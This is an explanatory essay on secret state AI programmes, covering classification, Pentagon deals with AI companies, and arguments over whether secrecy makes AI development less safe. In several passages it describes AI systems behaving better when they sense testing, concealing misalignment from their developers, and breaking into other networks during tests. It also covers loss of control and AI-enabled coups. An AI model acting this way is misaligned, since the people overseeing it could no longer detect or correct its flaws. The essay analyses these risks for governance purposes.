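# Secret government AI programmes and whether officials understand the risks

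## What counts as a secret state AI programme

A secret state AI programme is AI development that a government funds or directs and whose existence, methods or results it keeps from the public, usually by classifying them. Some people fear that a government could use such a programme to build a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability yet reached, or even artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches capable humans across nearly all cognitive work. They also fear that the officials in charge (political leaders, civil servants and officers who are not AI researchers) might not understand how the work could go wrong, while the specialists who build and test such systems would.

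Here, "go wrong" means that an AI system does something its developers did not intend. Developers train a modern AI model rather than writing out its behaviour by hand. They adjust its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until its outputs score well on examples and tests. A good score does not guarantee that the model will do what they want in a situation nobody tested. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. The worst result of failing at alignment is loss of control, in which the system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or reverse. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reserve the term "loss of control" for AI that disempowers humanity. They regard that as the default outcome if anyone soon builds superintelligence,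 AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Many specialists think this outcome is much less likely, but smaller failures have already happened. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, points to disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models broke into other companies' networks during testing.

### How work becomes secret

Sensitive information must meet several conditions before the US government can classify it under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. The government must own or control the information, or someone must have produced it for the government. It must concern a subject listed in the order, such as weapons, intelligence methods or science that bears on national security. An official with the authority to classify it must also judge that disclosure could damage national security. The classification level depends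 on the expected harm: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. Anyone who reuses the information must keep its classification marking.

A model that a company trains with its own money is a trade secret, however dangerous it may be. Classification applies when the government pays for a special version, gives the model secret data or records how officials use the answers. AI has no equivalent of the unusual rule for nuclear weapons in the Atomic Energy Act, under which design information counts as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out.

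Access to classified material requires both a clearance and a "need to know". A clearance is a finding, after a background investigation, that a person can be trusted with information up to a certain level. Need to know is a separate judgement that the person's task requires a particular piece of information, so an engineer with a Top Secret clearance still cannot browse Top Secret files at will. Compartmentalisation extends this by splitting secret work so that each person sees only the part their task requires. The military does this most strictly in special access programmes, which add their own list of approved people and extra security rules to those of the ordinary levels. The Pentagon admits that some of these programmes exist, but others are "unacknowledged", and even most people with the highest clearance do not know of them.

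*Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes an October 2026 memo in which the people who run this system blame outdated classification and declassification procedures for "dysfunction" that endangers the department's mission.

"Secret government AI" refers to three different activities. A state can run a company's model on its classified networks, have a model trained or adapted on secret material, or try to build AGI itself. There is good public evidence about the first, patchy evidence about the second and almost none about the third.

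### Company models on classified networks

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million each (CDAO, 2025). In February 2026 Anthropic was still the only one of these companies with a model in classified settings, and it was available there only through third parties, according to iTnews' *Pentagon pushing AI companies to expand on classified networks*. The same report gives mission planning and weapons targeting as examples of what those networks handle. OpenAI soon reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI said its models would run only in the cloud, behind safety software that it controls, with cleared OpenAI staff involved (Outlook Business, *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't*).

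The larger step came on 1 May 2026, when the War Department (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) published a press release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, listing eight companies that would deploy their technology on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". They were the AI developers OpenAI, Google, Reflection and SpaceX (which now includes xAI), the chipmaker Nvidia, and Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, which mainly supply computing infrastructure and software. The agreements covered Impact Levels 6 and 7, the department's grades for networks that hold Secret and more sensitive data. Anthropic was absent because of a dispute over limits on military use. By September the department had moved about 90% of its classified work off Anthropic's models, its research chief Emil Michael told reporters (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all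 classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

Almost none of this is AI development by the state. The companies trained the models, mostly for commercial customers, and the government rents them. The public cannot see the terms or the uses. In a July letter to the defence secretary, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that the department had given Congress and the public no meaningful detail about its safeguards or testing, and asked for the full text of all eight agreements (Warren, 2026). She also asked why the department had picked Reflection, which had not yet released a model. Warren is a political opponent of the administration, but the press release supports her complaint about the lack of detail, since it names the companies and the networks but does not mention limits or tests.

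### Models adapted for the state or trained on its secrets

The public knows more about adapted models than the Pentagon volunteered, because The Intercept, a news site, sued for the contracts under the Freedom of Information Act. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted, from the four deals of July 2025 and their later amendments. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting", and all four deals provide for two-way information sharing. Company engineers and the military were to shape the tools together, which goes beyond renting a finished product.

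The clause that has drawn the most attention sought a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates", meaning it would seldom turn down a military request. OpenAI told The Intercept that the department had proposed this wording in a draft, that the company rejected it and that the signed contract does not contain it. But *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the lawsuit had asked for final documents only, and that nothing in the release was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The Pentagon has since said that the phrase appears in no active contract, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*.

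By OpenAI's own account, the Pentagon did ask, but it is unclear from the outside whether it got what it asked for. Refusals mainly guard against misuse, where a person orders something harmful and the model complies. A model that seldom refuses therefore removes a check on the people giving the orders. It is not for that reason more likely to escape its operators' control, and it might even be more obedient.

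Training on classified data would be a further step. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2026, citing a defence official, that the Pentagon was planning secure environments for it. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* explains that models in classified settings could until then read secret documents and answer questions about them, but did not permanently learn from them. Under the plan, a copy of a company's model would be trained further in a data centre accredited for secret work to produce a military version. The department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with clearances. The Pentagon meant to try the method first on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. The extract in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* adds that the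 Pentagon did not comment. The reporting describes a plan and does not show that the training has begun.

If the training goes ahead, it will conflict with the need-to-know principle. A filing system can keep compartments apart, but training mixes everything it uses into one set of weights. Aalok Mehta, who directs the Wadhwani AI Center, warned in the same reporting that a model might reveal a secret, such as an agent's name, to military users who aren't cleared to know it, according to *Πεντάγωνο*, a Greek account on myportal.gr. One remedy is to train a separate model for each compartment. That would protect the secrets, but very few people could then compare the models.

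This second kind of work fits the definition of a secret state AI programme more closely than anything else on the public record, because a government directs the development and hides the result. It is still far from a secret attempt at AGI, since the base model, which is the capable part, comes from a company.

### A state-run project to build AGI

Barnett and Scher describe an American version of such an effort in their "US National Project" scenario, in which the government races to develop advanced AI and to establish unilateral control over AI development worldwide. They present it as a possible future. In May 2025 they described the present as close to another of their scenarios, "Light-Touch", in which private companies build the systems and the government intervenes little. The government has since become a much bigger customer, but an "AGI Manhattan Project" remains a proposal and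 stated policy has not fundamentally changed. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order issued in June, credits American leadership in AI to private industry and light regulation.

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is the closest thing to a national AI project that the United States has announced. The order directs the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and the government's scientific data in one platform, train scientific models there and have AI agents automate parts of research. The mission's declared targets are fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials, but it is easy to mistake for an AGI programme because the order compares its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The mission itself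 is public, though some of the work may well be classified, since the same department looks after the nuclear arsenal.

Official names can now mislead. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order of 29 September, tells federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, the new term keeps the existing statutory definition of AI, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. That definition is broad enough to include a spam filter, whereas "superintelligence", written as one word, keeps its older and much more demanding meaning among researchers. In November the Pentagon's AI office accordingly became the Super Intelligence Office, with its programmes unchanged, and its head spoke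 of harnessing "sovereign Super Intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. A separate Super Intelligence Force coordinates federal AI policy under the Director of National Intelligence. Neither body's name is evidence that the government has, or is building, superintelligence in the researchers' sense. Some experts in Terrill's *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026) call the federal term "more aspirational than accurate".

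China's documented state AI work is substantial but rather mundane. The State Council's public 2017 plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of Georgetown University, identified 343 contracts for AI equipment in the Chinese military's public purchasing records for 2020. The equipment was for purposes such as autonomous vehicles, intelligence analysis and predicting when machinery will need repair. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers with ties to the military had adapted Llama, a model that Meta had released for anyone to download, into a tool for military intelligence. These are applications of AI, and the Llama tool belongs with the adapted models described above. None of this amounts to a state-run AGI project. But public purchasing records exclude secret purchases, and evidence from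 2020 and 2024 is old in this field.

### What the lack of evidence is worth

No public evidence shows a hidden frontier-model programme in the United States, China or anywhere else. This is reassuring only to the extent that such a programme would be likely to leave traces.

Suppose someone starts with a 10% credence that a particular state runs a secret AI programme of a given size, and thinks it 80% likely that such a programme would have left some public trace by now. Finding no trace should then lower their credence to about 2%. If they think a trace is only 10% likely, finding none should lower it to about 9%. These figures are illustrative, but they show that the disagreement is about how likely a programme is to leave a trace.

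The higher figure seems more reasonable for a programme that trains its own frontier model from scratch. Barnett and Scher judge that AI projects are probably quite visible at present, because frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change. For a programme that adapts an existing model, the lower figure is more reasonable. Even unclassified records are easy to miss. In *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, Poulson reports finding a $3.5 million OpenAI contract with the military's cyberwarfare branch in a federal procurement database. It had attracted almost no notice, partly because readers need a government login to view it. If journalists can overlook a contract the government has disclosed, a lack of press reports is very weak evidence that an unacknowledged special access programme doesn't exist.

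Reports of clumsy government technology are weak evidence too. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Anthropic's Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems. That suggests ordinary Pentagon offices lag behind the private sector, but an official who knew of a far better system in a classified compartment would not be free to mention it.

### Three claims inside one worry

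People who worry about secret state AI often make three claims at once: officials do not understand the technology, they will build it in secret, and scientists would have done better. Each could be true even if the others are false.

1. Secrecy lowers safety. The mechanism would be that fewer people can find mistakes, compare results or raise an alarm. It could fail if secrecy also keeps weights away from thieves or lets a project slow down without public pressure. The claim also bites differently on each kind of programme. A company model on a classified network has had most of its safety testing outside the wall, an adapted model has had part of it there, and a state AGI project might have had none.

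2. Officials understand the danger less than specialists do. The Intercept's contracts offer a small piece of evidence, since they had the companies supply "risk forecasting" to help the Pentagon understand the dangers of coming models. That implies a gap, and also that someone in the department knew of it. Khlaaf objects that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess the risks of their own products, so officials might end up with the sellers' understanding.

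3. Specialists in charge would act more safely. This does not follow from the second claim. A person can understand a danger very well and run the risk anyway, for money or glory, or because a rival seems close behind.

The first claim does not depend on any difference between officials and scientists, because a secret programme led by excellent scientists could still have too few outsiders to check it. The other two would apply equally to a national project that published everything. A state programme would have to hire specialists, so gaps in officials' understanding do harm mainly where officials can overrule those specialists, or where compartments keep the specialists' warnings from reaching them.

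## The case that a secret programme would be less safe

The argument that secrecy lowers safety assumes that a government is willing to press ahead with AI that might escape its control, and that secrecy makes the people inside the programme worse at noticing when something is wrong. Much of the early writing was about the first assumption.

### Why a government might press ahead

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers described a discussion with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design better AI systems, those design better ones still, and human abilities soon fall far behind. *Snowdenizing UFAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes his account. The consensus was that the US military and other parts of the government would not try to prevent such AI despite the danger, because prevention would only make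 it more likely that a foreign power built it first.

The cadets and staff had discussed the risk with someone who took it seriously and still expected their government to go ahead, so their answer was not based on ignorance of the risk. But this is weak evidence, because it comes from one participant's account of a single conversation with people who would not be making the decision.

Historical evidence does not settle the matter either. Carl Shulman (2011), then at the institute that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examined the fear that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations at the time made this seem extremely improbable, so nobody in charge had to choose between a decisive weapon and a serious chance of global catastrophe. He concludes that the historical record provides relatively little evidence of what leaders would do if they faced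 that choice.

One reader of *Snowdenizing UFAI* guessed that the US government would have called off the test only if the chance of disaster had reached somewhere between 1% and 10%, a threshold the reader called insanely high. The reader added that the project's military managers knew they could not judge such a calculation, so they would probably have accepted a firm "too risky" from the physicists. On this view, officials who know they don't understand a danger might be safer than officials who half understand it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that an AI race could push officials to tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. It also predicts that racing would promote secrecy, which would make public debate about the risk harder.

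*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of earlier proposals, explains how secrecy encourages countries to race to build AGI. The first country with AGI could gain an immense military and economic advantage, so limits in one country might encourage others to go faster. Every country might prefer a treaty to a race, but the survey cites the economist James Miller's argument that most would break such a treaty because they could pursue AGI in secret with little fear of detection. Miller also expects developers to take more risks as their number grows, since each can reason that someone else will take the risk first. Sotala and Yampolskiy call an AGI arms race one of the worst possible scenarios and support regulation for that reason, though they admit they don't know which kind would work.

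Miller's argument that a treaty would lead to cheating depends on AGI development being easy to hide. The survey cites several writers who thought AGI would need much less infrastructure than nuclear weapons. Their view looks weaker now, given how many chips frontier training needs. The survey also noted that cutting-edge research usually requires investments that outsiders might detect.

### A pledge to blow the whistle

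*Snowdenizing UFAI* starts from the West Point answer and asks how to slow such a government down. "UFAI" stands for "unfriendly AI", the forum's term for AI that does not share human goals. The post assumes any AGI will be unfriendly unless its builders make friendliness a primary aim from the start. It considers the American defence and intelligence agencies top candidates to build one, because they can get the money and at least some of the best people. It predicts that managers inside such a project would probably ignore or suppress anyone who warned of the danger, as hierarchies tend to do.

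Its remedy is for AI researchers to pledge to fight unsafe AGI through internal channels, with outside allies or by telling the public. The title refers to Edward Snowden, the contractor who in 2013 leaked documents about mass surveillance by American intelligence agencies. The plan depends more on the fear of leaks than on leaks themselves. Managers who suspect that many of the best researchers might talk will vet more applicants, share less information and make staff open sensitive files in pairs, all of which takes time.

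Readers soon objected that a government could hire researchers who had not taken the pledge, or who credibly promised to break it, so the pledge's first effect would be to remove people who care about safety from the project that needs them. Another reader estimated that there had been perhaps ten or twenty ethically motivated leaks in the previous two decades, among roughly five million Americans with high clearances, which gives project leaders little reason to fear one. Several also doubted that exposure would stop a programme that a superpower badly wanted, and thought it might only make the government hurry and hide the work better.

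The hiring objection seems right. The pledge also has a drawback that its supporters did not consider. Suspicious managers add compartments, which slows a project down and leaves even fewer people able to see what is going wrong. The pledge might therefore delay the programme but make it less safe.

### Kokotajlo's argument

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads a small forecasting group, made the fullest version of this case in April 2025, in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defines AGI as AI that is at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He imagines a company's project in which the White House becomes involved, so not every step of his argument applies to a programme that the state runs itself.

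1. There is a good chance that someone will train AGI before 2030, and the builders could keep it secret for some months. When he wrote, he guessed that three to nine months typically passed between a company's first having a frontier capability and announcing it. Better security would lengthen the gap, and AI that does research would reduce the number of people who have to know.

2. The project's leaders will want to stay hidden for longer. They will fear a public backlash, a harder race with competitors and enemies who might shut them down.

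3. They will tell the White House anyway. A president who first hears of the project from a whistleblower might close it. One who already knows, and who has heard that the work must be kept from China, is likelier to think of the whistleblower as a traitor.

4. Only a few dozen people will then have the job of finding out whether the newest systems are aligned. A similarly small group of company leaders and selected officials will read the reports and decide which worries to act on. The president cannot evaluate the safety case, which is the developer's argument that a system is safe enough, and each outside expert he might consult is another possible leak.

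5. Hurried development will produce many alignment failures that people can notice and fix, and at least a few in which the system tries to stop them from noticing. Once AI is broadly more capable than people and has wide access to computers, a single concealed failure could be catastrophic.

6. The most likely result is superhuman AI that is misaligned while the people in charge believe it is aligned.

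The step of telling the White House does not apply to a state-run programme, because the government is involved from the start. The pressure against outside experts and whistleblowers would probably be stronger than at a company, since a state can imprison leakers as well as sack them.

The argument depends most on its fifth step. If concealed failures are rare or easy to spot, a few dozen competent people may be enough. If no known method can detect them, opening the project to thousands of outsiders would not help much, except by showing more people that development should stop. The argument is therefore strongest for flaws of medium difficulty, which a small team would probably miss and a large research community would probably find. Kokotajlo thinks that openness could bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. He does not show that the dangerous flaws are of this kind,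 though nobody has shown otherwise. He compares AI development with rocketry. SpaceX can simulate a launch using well-understood physical laws, and the rocket may still explode, whereas AI developers have no comparable laws linking a model's training to the goals it ends up with.

He also gives rough percentages for different kinds of misalignment, but they are hard to use because they include a "Type 0" and a "type 6" that aren't in his list of categories, and they add up to 95%.

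Kokotajlo used to hold the opposite view, because he thought that openness would intensify the race and that whoever cut corners on safety, or used AGI most aggressively, would win it. He now believes that the race is happening to a significant extent anyway, since rivals will go almost as fast as they can whether or not a company announces its milestones. He also thinks the Chinese government will probably learn of an American project through spying, even if the American public doesn't. Secrecy would then shut out critics without keeping the project hidden from China, as he says happened when the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress but Moscow found out about it.

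He had also pictured openness too simply, as a choice between total secrecy and giving everyone the code and weights. He now favours a middle course in which the public knows what the latest systems can do, outside scientists can study those systems and look for flaws in the safety case, and terrorists still can't get the weights. He says he is not confident in any of this, and is even less confident in particular policies.

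#### The second worry: who holds the power

Kokotajlo thinks that even if the secret project succeeds and the AI does exactly what its makers want, the outcome could still be very bad, because the same tiny group would have unprecedented power. They could tell the AI to help them take over the US government and later the world. In a less dramatic case he describes, the leaders might fear being tried for earlier reckless decisions if they give up control, so they ask the AI how to avoid a trial. He used to hope that good people would get to AGI first, but he now expects the situation to be chaotic enough to tempt good people too.

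The worry about who controls the AI is separate from the worry about alignment. Better alignment makes the AI more useful to whoever controls it, so a secret project that solves the technical problem makes the political one worse. The political problem also doesn't depend on officials misunderstanding AI, since a president who understood AGI perfectly would have more reason to keep it for himself.

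A commenter under the LessWrong copy of *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* doubted that openness would keep power from concentrating in a small group. The commenter argued that power will go to whoever decides the system's goals, and that announcing the project tells the government what to seize. The commenter added that there is no reliable way to determine what humanity as a whole wants, so some small group will end up deciding anyway. This is a serious objection to openness as a remedy, but a weaker defence of secrecy, because a group that has to act in view of courts, legislators and voters can get away with less than one that nobody knows about.

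### How a flaw gets through

Secrecy can weaken checking in several ways, and the simplest is by reducing the number of reviewers. If each reviewer independently has a 20% chance of catching a given flaw, the probability that all of them miss it is about 33% with five reviewers (0.8⁵) and about 1 in 70,000 with fifty (0.8⁵⁰). If too few reviewers were the only problem, a secret programme could solve it by giving security clearance to 45 more people.

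But reviewers are not independent. Suppose that 30% of flaws are invisible to everyone with the same training, and that each reviewer's 0.2 chance of finding a flaw applies only to the other 70%. Five reviewers now miss 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.33, or 53% of all flaws. Fifty miss 30%, and adding more would not reduce that share. Now add people from a second background, whose blind spots are just as large but unrelated to those of the first group. Five reviewers from each background together miss 0.53 × 0.53, or 28%, which is slightly better than fifty from one background.

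These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the size of a classified project's safety team matters less than whether its members would all miss the same problems.

Hiring for secrecy probably reduces disagreement within a programme. US security clearances generally go only to citizens, which excludes many AI researchers, and the vetting doesn't select for people who contradict their superiors. If the programme also favours loyal candidates, its staff will tend to share assumptions about the rival, the deadline and the need for the project. The effect should be smaller in a programme that draws on large national laboratories, whose cleared staff come from many disciplines, than in one that takes a single team from one company.

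AI systems might fill in for some of the missing human reviewers. A secret project could set thousands of copies of a model to review its work, and none would need a security clearance. In the calculation above, though, the copies would count as only one kind of reviewer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warns in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that AIs built from the same template might all contain the same control flaw.

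A good reviewer also needs access to the relevant evidence and to someone who can act on it. One compartment might test a model and find that it behaves a little better when it can tell it is being tested, while another, which runs the computers, finds network traffic it can't explain. Each finding looks minor on its own, but together they should stop the project, and under need-to-know rules there may be nobody who sees both. Warnings also get lost as they move up the hierarchy. If a concern has to go through three managers, and each passes it on 70% of the time, it has about a 34% chance of reaching the top.

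The leaders hear mostly from people who have staked their careers on the project. Bostrom argues that this should distort judgements of safety more than judgements of capability. A developer who overestimates what a system can do soon finds out when it fails at the task, but one who overestimates its safety may not find out until it is too late. Outsiders are therefore more valuable for checking safety than for making the system stronger. He adds that they may also care more about safety, since everyone benefits from it while the developer gets most of the gain from a better product. If the team is exceptionally careful and altruistic, however, outsiders might weaken its concern for safety.

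One reader of *Snowdenizing UFAI* objected that insiders would be careful because people take more care over dangers that would kill them, and pointed out that the Manhattan Project's scientists investigated whether a test could ignite the atmosphere. This seems a good reason to expect that a secret team would look for a catastrophic flaw once somebody had thought of it, but it is less reassuring about flaws that nobody on the team has imagined. The reader still feared that the builders would check that the AI was safe for themselves and take less care over everyone else.

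### The reply: openness can speed up a race

The best argument for secrecy is that openness could leave no time to fix the flaws that outsiders find. Bostrom mostly uses "openness" to mean prompt publication of code, algorithms and scientific ideas. If everyone has these, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front when superintelligence is within reach.

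In a close race, a developer cannot pause for long without losing its lead. If the control system for an AI needs six more months of work after the AI itself is ready, a developer with a two-month lead will fall behind if it stops to finish that work. A close race also discourages safety measures that reduce performance. A developer far ahead could, for a while, run a safe AI that is a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. With rivals close behind, doing so might give the lead to someone less careful. The more rivals there are, the more likely it is that at least one will proceed without adequate safeguards.

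*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this worry mathematically. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner avoids disaster with probability s. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 1, a team regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster.

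Suppose two teams with enmity e know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety level s, the other team can overtake by choosing a level just under s − d, which gives it a payoff of almost s − d. If it stays behind, its payoff is (1 − e)s. Overtaking is better for it if s − d is greater than (1 − e)s, which means s is greater than d/e. To stay ahead, the leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most d/e, or 1 if d/e is higher than that. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (e = 1), the leader chooses 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. If the enmity falls by half, the leader can choose 0.6 and the risk falls to 40%.

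*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes the model's three information conditions, in which teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. In each, every team makes its best choice given how the others will behave. According to the abstract of *Racing to the precipice*, more teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially if risk-taking matters more than skill. The paper describes as surprising its finding that the danger also grows as the teams learn more about one another.

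The model's rules give the following risks of disaster for two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1:

| What each team knows | Full enmity (e = 1) | Half enmity (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest here because a weak team doesn't know that it is weak, and so has no special reason to gamble. But a real developer can test its own models and knows roughly how good they are. A secret programme can only hide its capability from the other side, so the relevant comparison is between the bottom two rows. In this example, hiding capability makes no difference to the risk under full enmity and raises it under half enmity. With other settings, hiding it can lower the risk. If capabilities range from 0 to 2, so that skill counts for more, and enmity is 0.5,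 the risk is 19% when each team knows only its own capability and 23% when each also knows the other's. The model therefore supports the claim that teams can be in more danger when they know more about one another, but it doesn't give a state a general reason to hide its progress.

The model also assumes that every team knows its own safety level exactly. A team that chooses 0.4 knows that it is running a 60% risk and accepts it to win. Kokotajlo worries about a team that believes it is at 0.9 when it is really at 0.4. Outside critics could correct that mistake, but the model doesn't include them. A secret project with a long lead might therefore choose to be careful and still misjudge how careful it has been.

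Rivals may also react to a programme they only suspect exists. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. It disputes the view, often put forward by supporters of racing, that AI competition is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. If the paper is right, a rival that suspects a secret programme may respond to what it fears the programme is doing, and will have no way of learning that the work is slower or more cautious than it appears.

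### Which kinds of openness the reply touches

Bostrom does not treat openness as one thing, and the reply has very different force against different kinds.

It is weakest as an argument against sharing safety findings. He calls openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", as long as it doesn't reveal too much else, and wants outside researchers to contribute where they can. He also generally welcomes openness about a project's goals and who governs it, since rivals who expect to share in the benefits have less reason to put speed before safety. Most of what Kokotajlo wants critics to see, such as the safety case and the reasoning behind important decisions, falls into these categories.

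The reply is strongest for code and algorithms, particularly late in the race, when publication could wipe out the lead that a careful developer needs. Early publication does less harm, because the ideas would probably have spread by late in the race anyway. The case against publishing weights is even clearer, since anyone who copies them has the finished model. Kokotajlo would keep them closed too, so the two sides agree on this point.

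The main disagreement is about disclosing capabilities. Bostrom thinks that doing so would help society prepare and improve forecasts of the danger, but that it might also worsen the race. It would also make it easier for a government to see when to take over a leading project, he notes. A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay argued that published test scores and wide access for researchers could fuel the race by showing competitors which line of research works, helping them raise money and letting them train their own models on the outputs. American companies probably spy on one another less effectively than Soviet intelligence spied on the Manhattan Project, so they would learn things they didn't already know. Another commenter replied that people in the industry and their investors mostly know what is happening, while everyone else can dismiss it as hype until a credible source confirms it.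 Another concern in the exchange was that the most careful companies might be giving information to the most reckless ones. None of the commenters had data on how much such disclosures would speed up the race, which would settle a good part of the dispute.

A programme that keeps its existence secret cannot easily separate these kinds of openness. If it publishes a new safety technique, it reveals that someone has a system that needs it, and if it asks an uncleared scientist to examine the safety case, it has to admit that the system exists. Hiding the programme's existence therefore excludes nearly all critics, whereas hiding only the weights and code excludes few, because scientists can probe a model through a controlled connection without being able to copy it. The racing argument also supports secrecy about existence much less than it supports secrecy about weights and code.

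## The case for state control

Supporters of state control think companies would be worse than governments at building AI once the technology is dangerous enough, because a company has to keep up with its competitors and can't defend itself alone against a foreign intelligence service. Few supporters think that governments are good at building AI.

### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known version of this argument in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays about superintelligence published in June 2024. OpenAI had fired him that April. He says he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document and the company treated this as a leak, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. He also started an investment fund for AGI, so he stands to gain if people believe his forecasts.

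In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicts some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects Washington to react as it did to Covid-19, by ignoring the problem for too long and then responding on an enormous scale within weeks. The trigger could be a frightening demonstration, such as an AI that hacks critical systems by itself, or the discovery that Chinese spies have infiltrated the leading AI companies. The atomic bomb project also started slowly. Albert Einstein's letter warned President Roosevelt in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941.

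The Project would not require formal nationalisation. Aschenbrenner imagines the main AI companies and cloud providers merging their efforts, more or less voluntarily, and working for the government much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. The government would keep the methods secret but not the project's existence. He does not want to repeat the Manhattan Project's secrecy towards Congress, and suggests that the Senate confirm the new project's key officials.

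His strongest reason for thinking that no start-up can handle superintelligence (he counts OpenAI and its rivals as start-ups) is the risk of theft. If China's intelligence services made stealing a model's weights their top priority, a private company probably couldn't stop them. Good protection would require extreme vetting and constant monitoring of staff, as well as physical defence of the data centres, and only a government can provide some of these measures. An American company's safety precautions would also achieve little if a thief could run the same model without them.

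He also wants a "sane chain of command". Superintelligence would at first be the most powerful weapon in existence, and a chief executive who controlled it might be able to overthrow the government. Democracies already control powerful weapons through elected leaders, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders, and he trusts these checks because they have lasted for centuries. He does not trust the special governance structures of AI companies, which he says collapsed at their first test. He is probably referring to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days.

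One of Aschenbrenner's footnotes weakens this argument. He says a chief executive would not need employees' help to carry out a coup, because AI would have replaced most of them by then. The same would be true of a president, because officers' refusal to obey is a check only while the president needs them.

Aschenbrenner's main claim is that the Project will happen. He does not claim to have shown that it would be safe, and he says he isn't confident that the government would run it competently. If it is coming anyway, he prefers an early start, because officials will need a couple of years to learn the subject and secure the laboratories.

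### The Gladstone investigation

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI. It wanted Congress to fund long-term contracts with AI and cloud companies, and the Pentagon to give AI equipment its highest priority rating. The commission's stated aim was to get AGI first, and it did not argue in its recommendation that a state programme would be safer.

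*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examines what such a project would involve. Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI risks. Over 12 months they interviewed more than 100 people, including laboratory researchers, former intelligence officers and special forces operators, and toured a data centre with some of them.

They conclude that China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American AI companies. One former OpenAI researcher told them about two security flaws. The first gave access to the weights of the company's most valuable model, and the second would have let any employee copy them off the servers undetected. He said managers had known about the flaws for months without fixing them, and he didn't know whether the flaws were ever fixed. The former operators found a way to disable a $2 billion data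 centre for at least six months with an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000. Preventing it would cost a few hundred thousand dollars.

The interviewees are anonymous and much of the text is blacked out, so outsiders can't check most of these claims. The claim about Chinese penetration depends heavily on the judgement of people whose job is to suspect it. The data centre finding is more convincing because the facility's own security chief estimated how long repairs would take.

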